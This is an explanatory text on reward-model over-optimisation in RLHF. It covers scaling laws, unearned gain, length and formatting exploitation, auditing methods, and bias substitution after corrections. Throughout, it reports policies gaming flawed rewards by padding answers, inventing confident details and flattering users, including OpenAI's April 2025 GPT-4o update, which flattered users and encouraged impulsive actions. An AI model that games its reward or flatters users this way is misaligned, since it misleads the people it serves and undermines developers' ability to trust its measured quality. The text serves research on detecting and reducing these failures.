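At first the policy usually improves, because even a flawed reward model agrees with people more often than not. With further training, the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality levels off or falls. This is called over-optimisation. A reward model is most accurate on answers like those in its preference data, but training moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, including unusual answers that the reward model overrates.

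In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) sampled many answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and kept the one that a very small reward model scored highest. With 10 samples, the winner was "A sponge", with a score of 0.23. With 100, it was a description of a tornado, with a score of 0.90. A much larger reward model, used as the standard of true quality, gave the sponge 0.48 and the tornado −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, so the researchers drew their conclusions from averages over many questions. With 30,000 samples of this riddle, for example, the winner was a pothole, which the larger model scored above the sponge.

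### The rise and fall of true quality

Human labels throughout training would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the gold reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy, using either best-of-N sampling or PPO, and tracked the gold model's score.

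Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The change in the gold score followed two formulas:

$$\text{best-of-}N:\;\; R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d) \qquad\qquad \text{RL:}\;\; R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $b$ sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$.

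Under best-of-N, quality peaks at $d=a/2b$. With made-up values of $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, the peak is a gain of 1 at $d=2$, where the KL divergence is 4. The KL divergence of best-of-N is at most $\log N-(N-1)/N$, so reaching the peak takes about 150 samples. Using either 6 or 22,000 samples would give a gain of about 0.75. The gain falls to zero when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak, compared with about 7.4 times under the RL formula.

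Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, and it then fitted results from up to 60,000. The RL formula cannot be right at the very start of training, where its slope is infinite.

Random error in the reward model is not enough to explain the fall in true quality. Suppose a score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of any rise in the score is then a real improvement, so true quality keeps rising, but more slowly than the score. For quality to fall, the errors must get worse as the policy's answers become less like the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues suggest answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the preference data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra text has stopped helping.

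*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy, so the penalty worked like stopping early. The paper warns that this result could depend on its training settings. Most of its RL runs had no KL penalty, which makes them a harsher test than ordinary RLHF. But a gold reward model cannot reveal cases where labellers' choices differ from what people want.

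*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO and similar methods also over-optimise, even though they leave out the reward model. It also reports that the RL formula fits their win rates as judged by GPT-4.

More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the gain in true quality:

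$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

$K$ is the KL divergence that developers allow, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality among answers, and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, allowing more divergence cannot raise the maximum gain. With $p=1$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million nearly doubles the useful divergence and raises the maximum gain by a factor of about 1.4.

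Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons explained 95–99% of the variation in peak quality, though a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. They added comparisons by adding prompts, so some of the benefit may come from covering more kinds of request. They used best-of-N and a mathematical reweighting of sampled answers rather than training a policy.

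### How much of the gain is unearned?

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured over-optimisation in RL with a KL penalty. They trained small Qwen and Llama policies, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, against reward models built from the same two families. The average of two larger reward models served as the gold score. Their measure of unearned gain is

$$\text{unearned share}=1-\frac{\text{rise in gold score}}{\text{rise in proxy score}}$$

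with both rises in standard deviations. If the proxy score rises by 2 and the gold score by 1, half the gain is unearned.

They also asked the models factual questions, and questions about things that don't exist, such as the provisions of the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". The table shows the results after 600 training steps, with the SFT models for comparison.

| Policy | Reward model | Unearned share | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
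|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (SFT only) | – | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None (SFT only) | – | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 98% | 30% |

Neither reward model could check facts, but they made different errors, which led the policies trained on them to behave differently. The Qwen reward model scored confident inventions above admissions of uncertainty, and policies trained on it invented details almost every time. Policies trained on the Llama reward model often avoided the question, typically by explaining how to look up the answer. They invented details less often but were also much less useful on questions that had answers.

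The unearned share grew during training. In one run it rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600, while the gold score peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat. Across runs, the gold score fell by no more than 0.10 standard deviations after its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty. This is consistent with the steeper falls Gao and colleagues saw without one, but the direct evidence is limited. In a single run with a weaker penalty, the gold score fell by 0.067 standard deviations, within the range of the other runs.

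Some unearned gain is unavoidable with any imperfect reward model. The reward models' scores had a correlation of about 0.71 with the gold score. If their errors were only random noise, a rise of one standard deviation in the proxy score would bring a rise of about 0.71 standard deviations in the gold score, so 29% of the gain would be unearned. Best-of-N sampling came close to this, with 24–37% of the gain unearned at a KL divergence of 4. The higher percentages after 600 steps of RL suggest that the policy also exploited systematic errors during long training.

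More preference data reduced the unearned share here too. With best-of-64 sampling, the share averaged 42% for reward models trained on 5,000 pairs, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000.

### What more frequent checks changed

Wang and colleagues then added random checks while training the Qwen policy with the Qwen reward model. A checked answer received the gold score instead of the proxy score, minus a penalty if the proxy had overrated it by more than a set amount. The researchers made penalties smaller as checks became more frequent, so that the expected penalty for a given overrating stayed the same. Because the gold score was now part of training, they used two separate judge models to compare the final answers with the SFT model's.

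| Answers checked | Size of fine | Win rate against SFT | Unearned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% | 41% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |

Frequent small penalties worked better than rare large ones. Checking 2% of answers halved the unearned share but barely improved the answers, possibly because a few enormous penalties dominated the updates they appeared in. Most of the improvement came when the checking rate rose from 2% to 5%.

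Frequent checks also put more gold scores into training, which could help even without fines. At a 5% check rate, checks without fines gave a win rate of 68.0%, so the gold scores alone explain about a third of the improvement. The researchers did not run this control at 20%. A 20% rate also requires many checks, about 61,000 in a 600-step run. Developers can instead collect fresh labels and update the reward model during training, as Reflection did for Beam.

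### How a flaw passes from labels to the policy

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, trace a hypothetical flaw through each stage of RLHF. Suppose people would normally split evenly between two answers, one of them more soothing. A fifth of the labels come from people under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the soothing answer, so its share of the labels rises to 53%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions does not remove this shift, because it is always in the same direction.

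A reward model that fits these labels exactly scores the soothing answer higher by $\log(0.53/0.47)$, or 0.12. The optimal RLHF policy multiplies the reference model's odds of giving that answer by $e^{0.12/\beta}$. If the reference model gives the two answers equally often, the optimal policy gives the soothing one 53% of the time at $\beta=1$, 77% at $\beta=0.1$ and almost always at $\beta=0.01$. A $\beta$ above 1 would reduce the flaw's effect, lowering the share to 51% at $\beta=5$.

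In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) found a much weaker effect than the low-$\beta$ calculation predicts. They planted an artificial preference in 1% of the training examples for small models. When a document contained a certain marker, the feedback favoured answers that included an odd string, such as a row of random capitals. The reward model learned this preference well, scoring answers with the string 0.48 and 0.53 points higher on two datasets when the marker was present. In the finished policy, the marker raised the string's log-probability by only 0.08 and 0.12, or 17% and 23% of the gap in the reward model, which made the string about 8% and 13% more likely.

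These percentages can't be used as a general rule for converting a reward model's preferences into changes in a policy. Each is a change in log-probability divided by a number of reward points, which are different units. The reward gap also compares the same answer with and without the marker, whereas RL depends on differences between answers to the same prompt, so some of the gap may never have influenced the policy. The percentages are also averages over separately trained policies, some of which clearly learned the preference while others hardly showed it.

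Chen and colleagues say the weakening is consistent with a KL penalty, but they used coefficients of only 0.01 and 0.04. At the optimum, a reward advantage of 0.48 for a rare string would raise its log-probability by about 12 even with the larger coefficient. The penalty could therefore explain the result only if training stopped far from the optimum. It probably did, because the policies made only one pass through the data, and RL could reinforce the string only when a policy wrote it.

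The experiment and the formula can both be right because they describe different amounts of training. A policy that has moved only part of the way to its optimum shows a weakened version of the flaw. Further training brings the policy closer to the optimum, which magnifies the flaw when $\beta$ is low. Raising $\beta$ moves the optimum back towards the reference model, which weakens the flaw but also gives up real improvements.

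### Longer answers

RL can train a policy to write longer answers even when the preference data do not favour them. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the shorter answer won 55.6% of the training pairs, yet RL lengthened the policies' average answers from about 220 tokens to between 308 and 847. On the SFT models' answers, the proxy and gold scores changed with length in almost the same way, so the flaw was hard to detect until RL had changed the policies.

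For the Qwen policies, each doubling in length was associated with an increase of about 0.1 standard deviations in the proxy score and about 0.04 in the gold score. For the Llama policies, the proxy score rose by nearly as much, but the gold score fell. The researchers suggest that the Qwen policies were adding detail while the Llama policies were padding. Length accounted for an estimated 14–30% of the unearned gain. This estimate is based on correlations, and it overlaps with the effect of formatting because bulleted lists also make answers longer.

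Wang and colleagues measured the effect of formatting directly by removing it from finished answers and scoring them again. Formatting accounted for 35% of the unearned gain when both policy and reward model were Qwen models, but at most 4% with the Llama reward model. Formatting also became more common in three larger public models (Tülu 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B). It rose by 15 to 24 percentage points between SFT and DPO, then stayed level during RL with verifiable rewards.

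A simple penalty on length cut answers to 152 tokens but lowered the win rate against SFT from 66.6% to 60.4%, probably because it discouraged useful text along with padding. Using the lower of two reward models' scores also reduced the win rate, to 61.4%, and answers grew to 728 tokens. Suppressing one bias can also leave the policy free to exploit another.

### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

A reward model can fail to penalise flattery without rewarding it. Wang and colleagues' reward models gave about the same score whether or not an answer accepted a user's mistaken suggestion, although the gold score was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower for answers that accepted it. The SFT models already tended to follow wrong suggestions, and RL changed this tendency by no more than 9 percentage points. This fits the formula in the previous section, which predicts no change when the reward does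 not distinguish the two kinds of answer. When the reward favoured agreement, Shapira and colleagues found that behaviour drifted in every configuration they tested, and they derived the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop it from increasing.

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows what can happen in a deployed product. The company released it in ChatGPT over 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions for the model) to limit the harm. The next day it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

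OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that the update had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a reward made of several signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also included changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

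A small change in reward weights can reverse which answer scores higher. OpenAI did not publish its weights, but suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.3 above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 1 point higher. The frank answer leads by 0.04 if the main signal has a weight of 80% and user ratings 20%, but trails by 0.09 if the weights are 70% and 30%. With $\beta=0.1$ and two answers that start out equally likely, this change reduces the optimal policy's share of frank answers from 60% to 29%.

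Offline evaluations of the update, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. But OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it had not asked its expert testers to look for the problem. Some of them still said that the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

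The A/B test was a poor check on this flaw because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had just become part of the reward. If people rate flattery highly, a flattering model will score well on both the reward and the test.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems, including those involving personality and deception, as reasons to block a release. It would act on expert testers' impressions even when A/B results were good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some updates, better offline and A/B tests, and public notes on known limitations. It said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction in training.

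OpenAI itself gave both accounts within days of the event, and neither includes an experiment that isolates the effect of the new signal. Later work at the company makes the explanation more plausible. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a reward model trained on the preferences of people similar to ChatGPT users favoured accepting the user's premise over questioning it.

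### Faults that SFT copies

SFT has a similar problem, because it trains a model on the faults in its demonstrations as well as their strengths. A model that fits its demonstrations perfectly will flatter users as often as the demonstrations do, but no more. RLHF can push flattery past that rate because, unlike SFT, it trains the model toward answers that score well, which is how the model in the previous section's example could go from 1% sycophantic answers to 60%.

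A fault can still spread beyond the cases in the demonstrations. Before any RL, the SFT models in the table invented details about nonexistent things in 83% and 95% of tests. Their training conversations probably contained few imaginary laws or towns, so the models more likely learned from ordinary demonstrations to answer every question confidently, or kept that habit from pretraining. Without tests of the base models, we can't tell which explanation is right.

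## What can an audit of a reward model reveal, and what can it miss?

An audit can show which answers a reward model overrates, and developers can run one before they train any policy. However, most audits use a fixed set of answers, while the policy keeps producing new ones during RLHF. A reward model can therefore pass an audit and still lead to a poor policy.

### Why test the reward model on its own?

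An auditor can use a reward model to score any answer to any prompt, including answers that no policy has written yet. Scoring a few thousand pairs takes very little compute compared with an RLHF run. An audit also helps to separate the possible causes of a policy's behaviour. If a finished policy flatters users, for example, the habit may have come from pretraining, SFT or the reward. Comparing the reward model's scores for flattering and frank answers to the same prompts shows whether it favours flattery.

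In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that a reward model's scores express the learned preferences more directly than a policy's answers, which also reflect the KL penalty and refusal training. When they looked at finetuned models' next-word probabilities instead, they mostly found common words such as "The" and "A".

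Outsiders can audit only the reward models they can access. In 2023, Interconnects' *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models* called on OpenAI, Anthropic or another leading laboratory to let researchers query theirs. Many reward models are now public, but *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) points out that outside researchers still cannot use tools that need the weights on the models in frontier laboratories' own training pipelines. Most of the evidence below therefore comes from open models that are small by current standards.

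### Accuracy benchmarks

The most common audit is an accuracy test. RewardBench, the first widely used one, gives the reward model prompts that each have a better and a worse answer, and counts how often the better answer scores higher, which would be 50% of the time by guessing.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to *RewardBench*, with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are unpublished questions that people asked chatbots, so developers are less likely to have trained on them. Most items have one correct answer and three wrong ones, which lowers the expected accuracy of random guessing to 25%. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average than on *RewardBench*.

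The table shows results for the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list. The best overall was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, with an average of 84.1.

| Category | What the reward model has to recognise | Best overall model | Range across the 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | An answer without invented facts | 84.6 | 67–87 |
| Precise instruction-following | An answer that meets a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 | 35–66 |
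| Mathematics | A correct solution | 77.6 | 62–90 |
| Safety | Appropriate compliance or refusal | 96.7 | 88–97 |
| Focus | An answer that stays on the question | 98.4 | 81–98 |
| Ties | Several equally correct answers | 81.2 | 67–91 |

Precise instruction-following was the weakest category, and 14 of the 21 models got fewer than half of its items right. A program can check the constraints in these items without error, so the results are a good argument for combining a reward model with checking programs, as Pyatkin and colleagues did in the experiment described earlier. This weakness may also help explain why preference training often improves judged quality more than it improves IFEval scores.

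The ties category tests how a reward model scores several correct answers to the same prompt, which ordinary accuracy doesn't measure. If the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, the model should score every correct colour above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the spread among the right ones. A wide spread can make the policy's answers less varied. If "red" scores 0.3 above "green", the optimal policy at $\beta=0.1$ makes the probability ratio of "red" to "green" about 20 times what it was in the reference model.

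### Changing one feature at a time

An accuracy score doesn't show why a reward model prefers an answer. To investigate this, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, had GPT-4 label the answers in a public preference dataset for 19 features, such as harmlessness, eloquence and positive sentiment, then fitted a regression that predicted a small reward model's scores from those labels. With the other features held constant, a harmless answer scored 2.09 points higher than a harmful one. Training on this dataset had moved the scores in the intended direction. An earlier version of the reward model, which had not trained on it, scored harmless answers 0.85 points lower than harmful ones, and the effect of eloquence shrank from 1.40 to 0.81 after training.

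In a regression, the apparent effect of one feature can come from another that usually accompanies it. Revel and colleagues therefore also rewrote answers to sound more positive, with only mild changes otherwise. They found that the rewriting made the reward model more likely to disagree with the human labels.

Even without any rewriting, the reward model disagreed with the labels on 26% of pairs drawn from its own training data. Some of those labels may have been wrong. GPT-4 agreed with 86% of the labels that the reward model had agreed with both before and after training on the dataset, but with only 34% of those the reward model had disagreed with both times. An auditor who counts every disagreement as the reward model's error will overstate its faults.

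*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of test into a statistical procedure. For each pair of answers, it calculates the reward model's confidence in the better one, $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, before and after a change that should not affect the ranking. Five changes alter the prompt, such as adding typos or an irrelevant web link. The other five alter the answers, such as replacing words with synonyms, adding headings and lists, or translating the text.

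The size of the effect is the average fall in confidence divided by the standard deviation of the changes. If confidence falls by 0.05 on average and the changes have a standard deviation of 0.1, the effect is 0.5. To check whether a fall could be due to chance, the procedure randomly flips the signs of the changes many times and counts how often the result is at least as large as the real one. It also corrects for the false alarms expected from running ten tests.

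Zang and colleagues applied this to 26 reward models. On general conversation, translation significantly lowered confidence in 22 models, and synonyms lowered it in 20. The Skywork model that leads the table above failed six of the ten tests, so high accuracy on clean text does not guarantee stable scores.

Passing also has limited meaning, because the procedure measures only how much confidence falls. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would pass all ten tests. A fall in confidence also doesn't necessarily change which answer scores highest.

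### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian and colleagues tested ten public reward models with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer, rather than choosing which answers to test. The vocabularies have about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma.

The results differed widely, even for two reward models from the same developer. One gave its highest scores to words such as "love" and "wonder" and its lowest mostly to slurs and words for violence. The other scored "freedom" highest and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code. Two reward models with similar benchmark ranks are therefore not interchangeable.

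Both also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups, including "homosexual". To see whether people would agree, the researchers compared reward models' rankings with those from a website where volunteers had ranked more than 7,000 things, people and concepts. The volunteers ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the reward models' average ranking was about 6,600th. An ordinary accuracy benchmark would not have found this problem. It probably arises because such words appear mostly in the rejected answers of safety data, so the reward model learns to penalise the word along with the abuse.

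Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, even after the researchers controlled for how positive the words were, although the strength of the effect depended on the question. This is consistent with the bias towards typical text in human labels, described in an earlier section, but Christian and colleagues suspect that the effect comes from the pretrained model.

The test is exhaustive only for answers one token long. Christian and colleagues used an automated search to extend parts of it to longer sequences, but they did not train a policy on these reward models. It is still unclear how much a low score for a single word affects whole answers.

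### Looking inside the scores

Some researchers examine the reward model's internal activity to find what causes a score. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to represent this activity with a few features at a time, drawn from a very large set. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable idea.

SARM, introduced by Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, builds the reward from such features. It cuts a Llama model off at a middle layer, passes that layer's activity through a sparse autoencoder, and adds up the result:

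$$r(x,y)=\sum_i w_i\,z_i(x,y)$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is a weight learned from preference data. Most $z_i$ are zero for any one answer, so an auditor can list the features that produced that answer's score. GPT-4o wrote a description of each feature from texts that activated it. For example, a feature described as harmful advice had a negative weight, and one described as ethical considerations had a positive weight.

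When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant, scores rose for good answers to safety prompts and barely changed elsewhere. This is partly because changing the weight can't affect the score of an answer in which the feature is inactive. The experiment shows that developers can adjust the scores, but the researchers did not test whether a policy trained on the adjusted scores would behave differently.

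The feature descriptions are also less reliable than the arithmetic. For example, the stock line "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask" activated the "ethical considerations" feature. An auditor who trusted that description might think the reward model rewarded ethical content when it was partly rewarding a polite ending.

SARM's readability did not require a large loss of accuracy. Its 4-billion-parameter version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2. Zhang and colleagues call this the best result in their comparison, but it would rank 18th on the list Malik and colleagues published.

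Nadaf tested whether a similar breakdown identifies the parts that matter in ordinary reward models. The score is a weighted sum of the model's final activity, which is the sum of what each layer adds, so an auditor can divide the score exactly among the parts. This is called attribution. Nadaf compared attribution with a causal test that replaces one part's activity on the preferred answer with its activity on the rejected answer, then measures the change in score.

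The two rankings did not match. Across 64 parts, their average rank correlation was −0.26 for one public reward model and −0.03 for another, where a perfect match would be 1. In one example, attribution scores were highest for parts in the last three layers, while swapping had the largest effects in the first two.

Nadaf's explanation is that later parts can compensate for a missing one, but this can't be the whole explanation, because nothing comes after the last layer. Perhaps the last layer added about the same amount to both answers' scores, so swapping would change little. The test covered only one pair of answers for each of three qualities and did not examine sparse-autoencoder features, so it doesn't refute SARM. It is still a good reason to run a causal test before accepting an explanation based on attribution.

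### ARGO: describing a reward model in words

All of these audits require someone to choose what to test or to interpret what turns up. In March 2026 OpenAI published a method that produces a written account of a reward model's preferences. In ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization), Sodhi and colleagues use reinforcement learning to search for a rubric, a written list of grading criteria, that leads a language-model judge to the same choices as the reward model. The judge itself never changes. The search minimises

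$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_1,y_2)}\Big[\text{KL}\big(P_{\text{RM}}(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)\,\big\|\,P_{\text{judge}}(y_1\succ y_2\mid x,\text{rubric})\big)\Big]$$

If the reward model gives the first answer a 90% chance of being preferred and the judge gives it 60%, that pair adds 0.23. If the judge gives it 85%, the pair adds only 0.01.

In each round, a language model writes a batch of candidate rubrics. The judge applies each rubric to a set of answer pairs, and the rubric receives a reward for matching the reward model's preferences. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to write the kinds of rubric that succeeded. Finally, the system rewrites the prompt for the next round based on what worked and what failed.

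Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. On new pairs, the best rubrics for the ordinary users' reward model reached about 76% accuracy, while rubrics trained directly on those users' choices reached about 64%. The researchers suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in individual choices and so gives the search a clearer target.

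The two rubrics differed in ways that matter for instruction-following:

- For ordinary users, relevance and usable content came first. The rubric said that lists, code and concrete steps were "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It favoured a confident tone that confirmed the user's view, and penalised excessive caution. Compliance with instructions and format was the last of its eight categories.
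- For policy experts, the rubric centred on accuracy and following instructions precisely. It penalised invented details, unrequested extras and false claims of having acted, such as saying that an email had been sent. It preferred a targeted question to a guess, and refusals of under 60 words.

A policy trained on the first reward model could learn to give people what they ask for with unjustified confidence. This reward model came up in the previous section in connection with the GPT-4o update, but Sodhi and colleagues don't say that OpenAI used it for that update.

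The two groups judged different prompts and answers, so the contrast between their rubrics reflects the material as well as the groups' tastes. A fairer comparison would show both groups the same prompts and answers.

ARGO also exposed a flaw in a reward model for web pages. The rubric put most weight on content, layout and typography, and less on whether a page worked. In one example, the reward model gave the higher score to a better-looking page with broken buttons.

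Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge that ARGO learns one rubric for a whole field, which may be too coarse when a sales report and a legal document need different criteria. They also don't know whether removing an unwanted preference from a rubric, then training a policy with the edited version, would remove the behaviour without causing new problems. The rubric agrees with the reward model on 76% of pairs, so it could be missing a preference that matters only in the other 24%. Even a rubric that predicts a reward model's choices may not describe how the model makes them.

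### Do audit scores predict the policy?

In the first of two tests of their benchmark, RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from the Tülu 3 8B SFT model, on tasks including mathematics, coding and instruction-following. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose, though the correlation was weaker for IFEval, an instruction-following test.

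Malik and colleagues then trained policies with PPO on 17 of the reward models. Benchmark scores separated poor reward models from adequate ones but otherwise did little to predict how good the resulting policy would be. On nine tasks, the SFT model averaged 54.1 and the DPO version averaged 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as the DPO version. Some reward models with even higher scores hardly improved the policy, usually because they had started from a different model than the policy had or had trained on a different set of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the reward model.

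The two tests probably differ because only PPO moves the policy away from the SFT model's usual answers.

Accuracy alone was a weak guide in other experiments too. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy separately with two reward models that had similar scores on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy's quality collapsed. In the Nemotron-Cascade experiments, Wang and colleagues found that RewardBench scores generally tracked reward-model quality, but a higher score did not always lead to a better policy. Policies trained with their 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise their reward by writing longer answers, whereas answer length stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter one.

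A benchmark closer to the intended use may better predict how well a policy trained with a reward model performs. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. The reward models' accuracy on M-RewardBench, a general multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' ratings, while their accuracy on CARE, a benchmark of cultural awareness, explained more than 60%.

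Zang and colleagues report an even stronger link for their stress tests, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The more a reward model's confidence fell under disturbance, the worse its policy did when training included the same kinds of disturbance. But they tested only ten reward models, five chosen for low risk and five for high risk, and leaving out the middle tends to exaggerate a correlation. They also compared each policy with one trained on undisturbed text using the same reward model, so the result concerns how well training withstands disturbance and is only weak evidence about which reward model gives the best policy.

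Accuracy misses so much partly because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose two reward models both score the right answer higher than the wrong one, the first by 0.1 and the second by 1, and the reference model gives both answers equally often. The two reward models have the same accuracy, but at $\beta=0.1$ the optimal policy gives the right answer 73% of the time with the first and more than 99.9% of the time with the second. If both scored the wrong answer higher by these margins, the second would lead to wrong answers far more often.

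### When a bias moves elsewhere

Developers often audit a reward model, find a bias and correct it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove that a second audit that relies on a fixed set of answers can't, in general, confirm that the correction worked.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a reward model overrates both length and confidence, and the developer removes the bonus for length.

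| Answer | True quality | Score before correction | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and careful | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Careful but padded | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Short, confident and wrong | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the reference model divides its answers equally between the first two and never gives the third, the correction raises the optimal policy's average quality from 0.80 to 0.90 at $\beta=0.1$. If the reference model instead gives each answer a third of the time, the correction lowers average quality from 0.79 to 0.01, because the optimal policy mostly gives the padded answer before the correction and the wrong answer after it.

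An audit of the reward model gives the same result in both cases, because the three answers and their scores are the same. It can show that the length bonus is gone and that the reward model still overrates confidence, but not which outcome will follow, because that depends on how often the reference model gives each answer.

The proof constructs four reference models for the same reward model, correction and audit set. In the first case, quality improves and no other bias changes. In the second, quality improves but another bias also changes. In the third, another bias changes and quality does not improve, which the researchers call bias substitution. In the fourth, quality falls and no other bias changes. Every score calculated from the audit set is identical in all four cases, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer in it.

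This shows only that a fixed audit can't guarantee that a correction will succeed, not that corrections usually fail. An audit set sampled from the reference model would be more informative, because an auditor could reweight the answers to estimate the optimal policy. Standard benchmarks instead use answers from many other models.

To see whether substitution happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with the Skywork reward model that leads the RewardBench 2 table. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens and ran each setting four times. The table compares the runs with no penalty to those with the 8-point penalty.

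| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change significantly. RLHF without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage to both.

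Lamparth and colleagues conclude that when length was penalised, the model exploited the reward model's preference for confidence instead. The rise in confidence is consistent with this, since hedging takes words and reward models tend to favour confident answers. But confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 points. A heavy length penalty could also have harmed accuracy directly, for example by discouraging the model from working through a question before answering. The experiment is stronger evidence that a correction can do harm while appearing to work than that increased confidence caused the harm.

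They also retested a published method for removing length bias from reward scores. Across all the answers to AlpacaEval prompts, the method cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But RLHF compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction. For three of them, this new bias was larger than the original.

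Their survey of 30 published works on correcting such biases found none with enough evidence to certify a correction. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the fall appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the method. Twelve others showed that the resulting policy had improved, but they did not track enough other biases. The other thirteen did not measure the change in the policy's true quality. The researchers set this strict standard themselves, and a method that fails it may still work.

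### Auditing the policy's own answers

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that an auditor can distinguish the four outcomes by comparing measurements of true quality and every other relevant bias in policies optimised with and without the correction. This proof is close to a restatement, because those measurements define the outcomes, but it is useful in practice because it specifies what developers need to collect.

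They recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-N sampling or a short RL run, then checking at least the correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy of the answers. Developers should repeat the test with reference models from at least two families. They should also report how much the correction changed the overall scale of the scores, since a larger scale has the same effect as a lower $\beta$.

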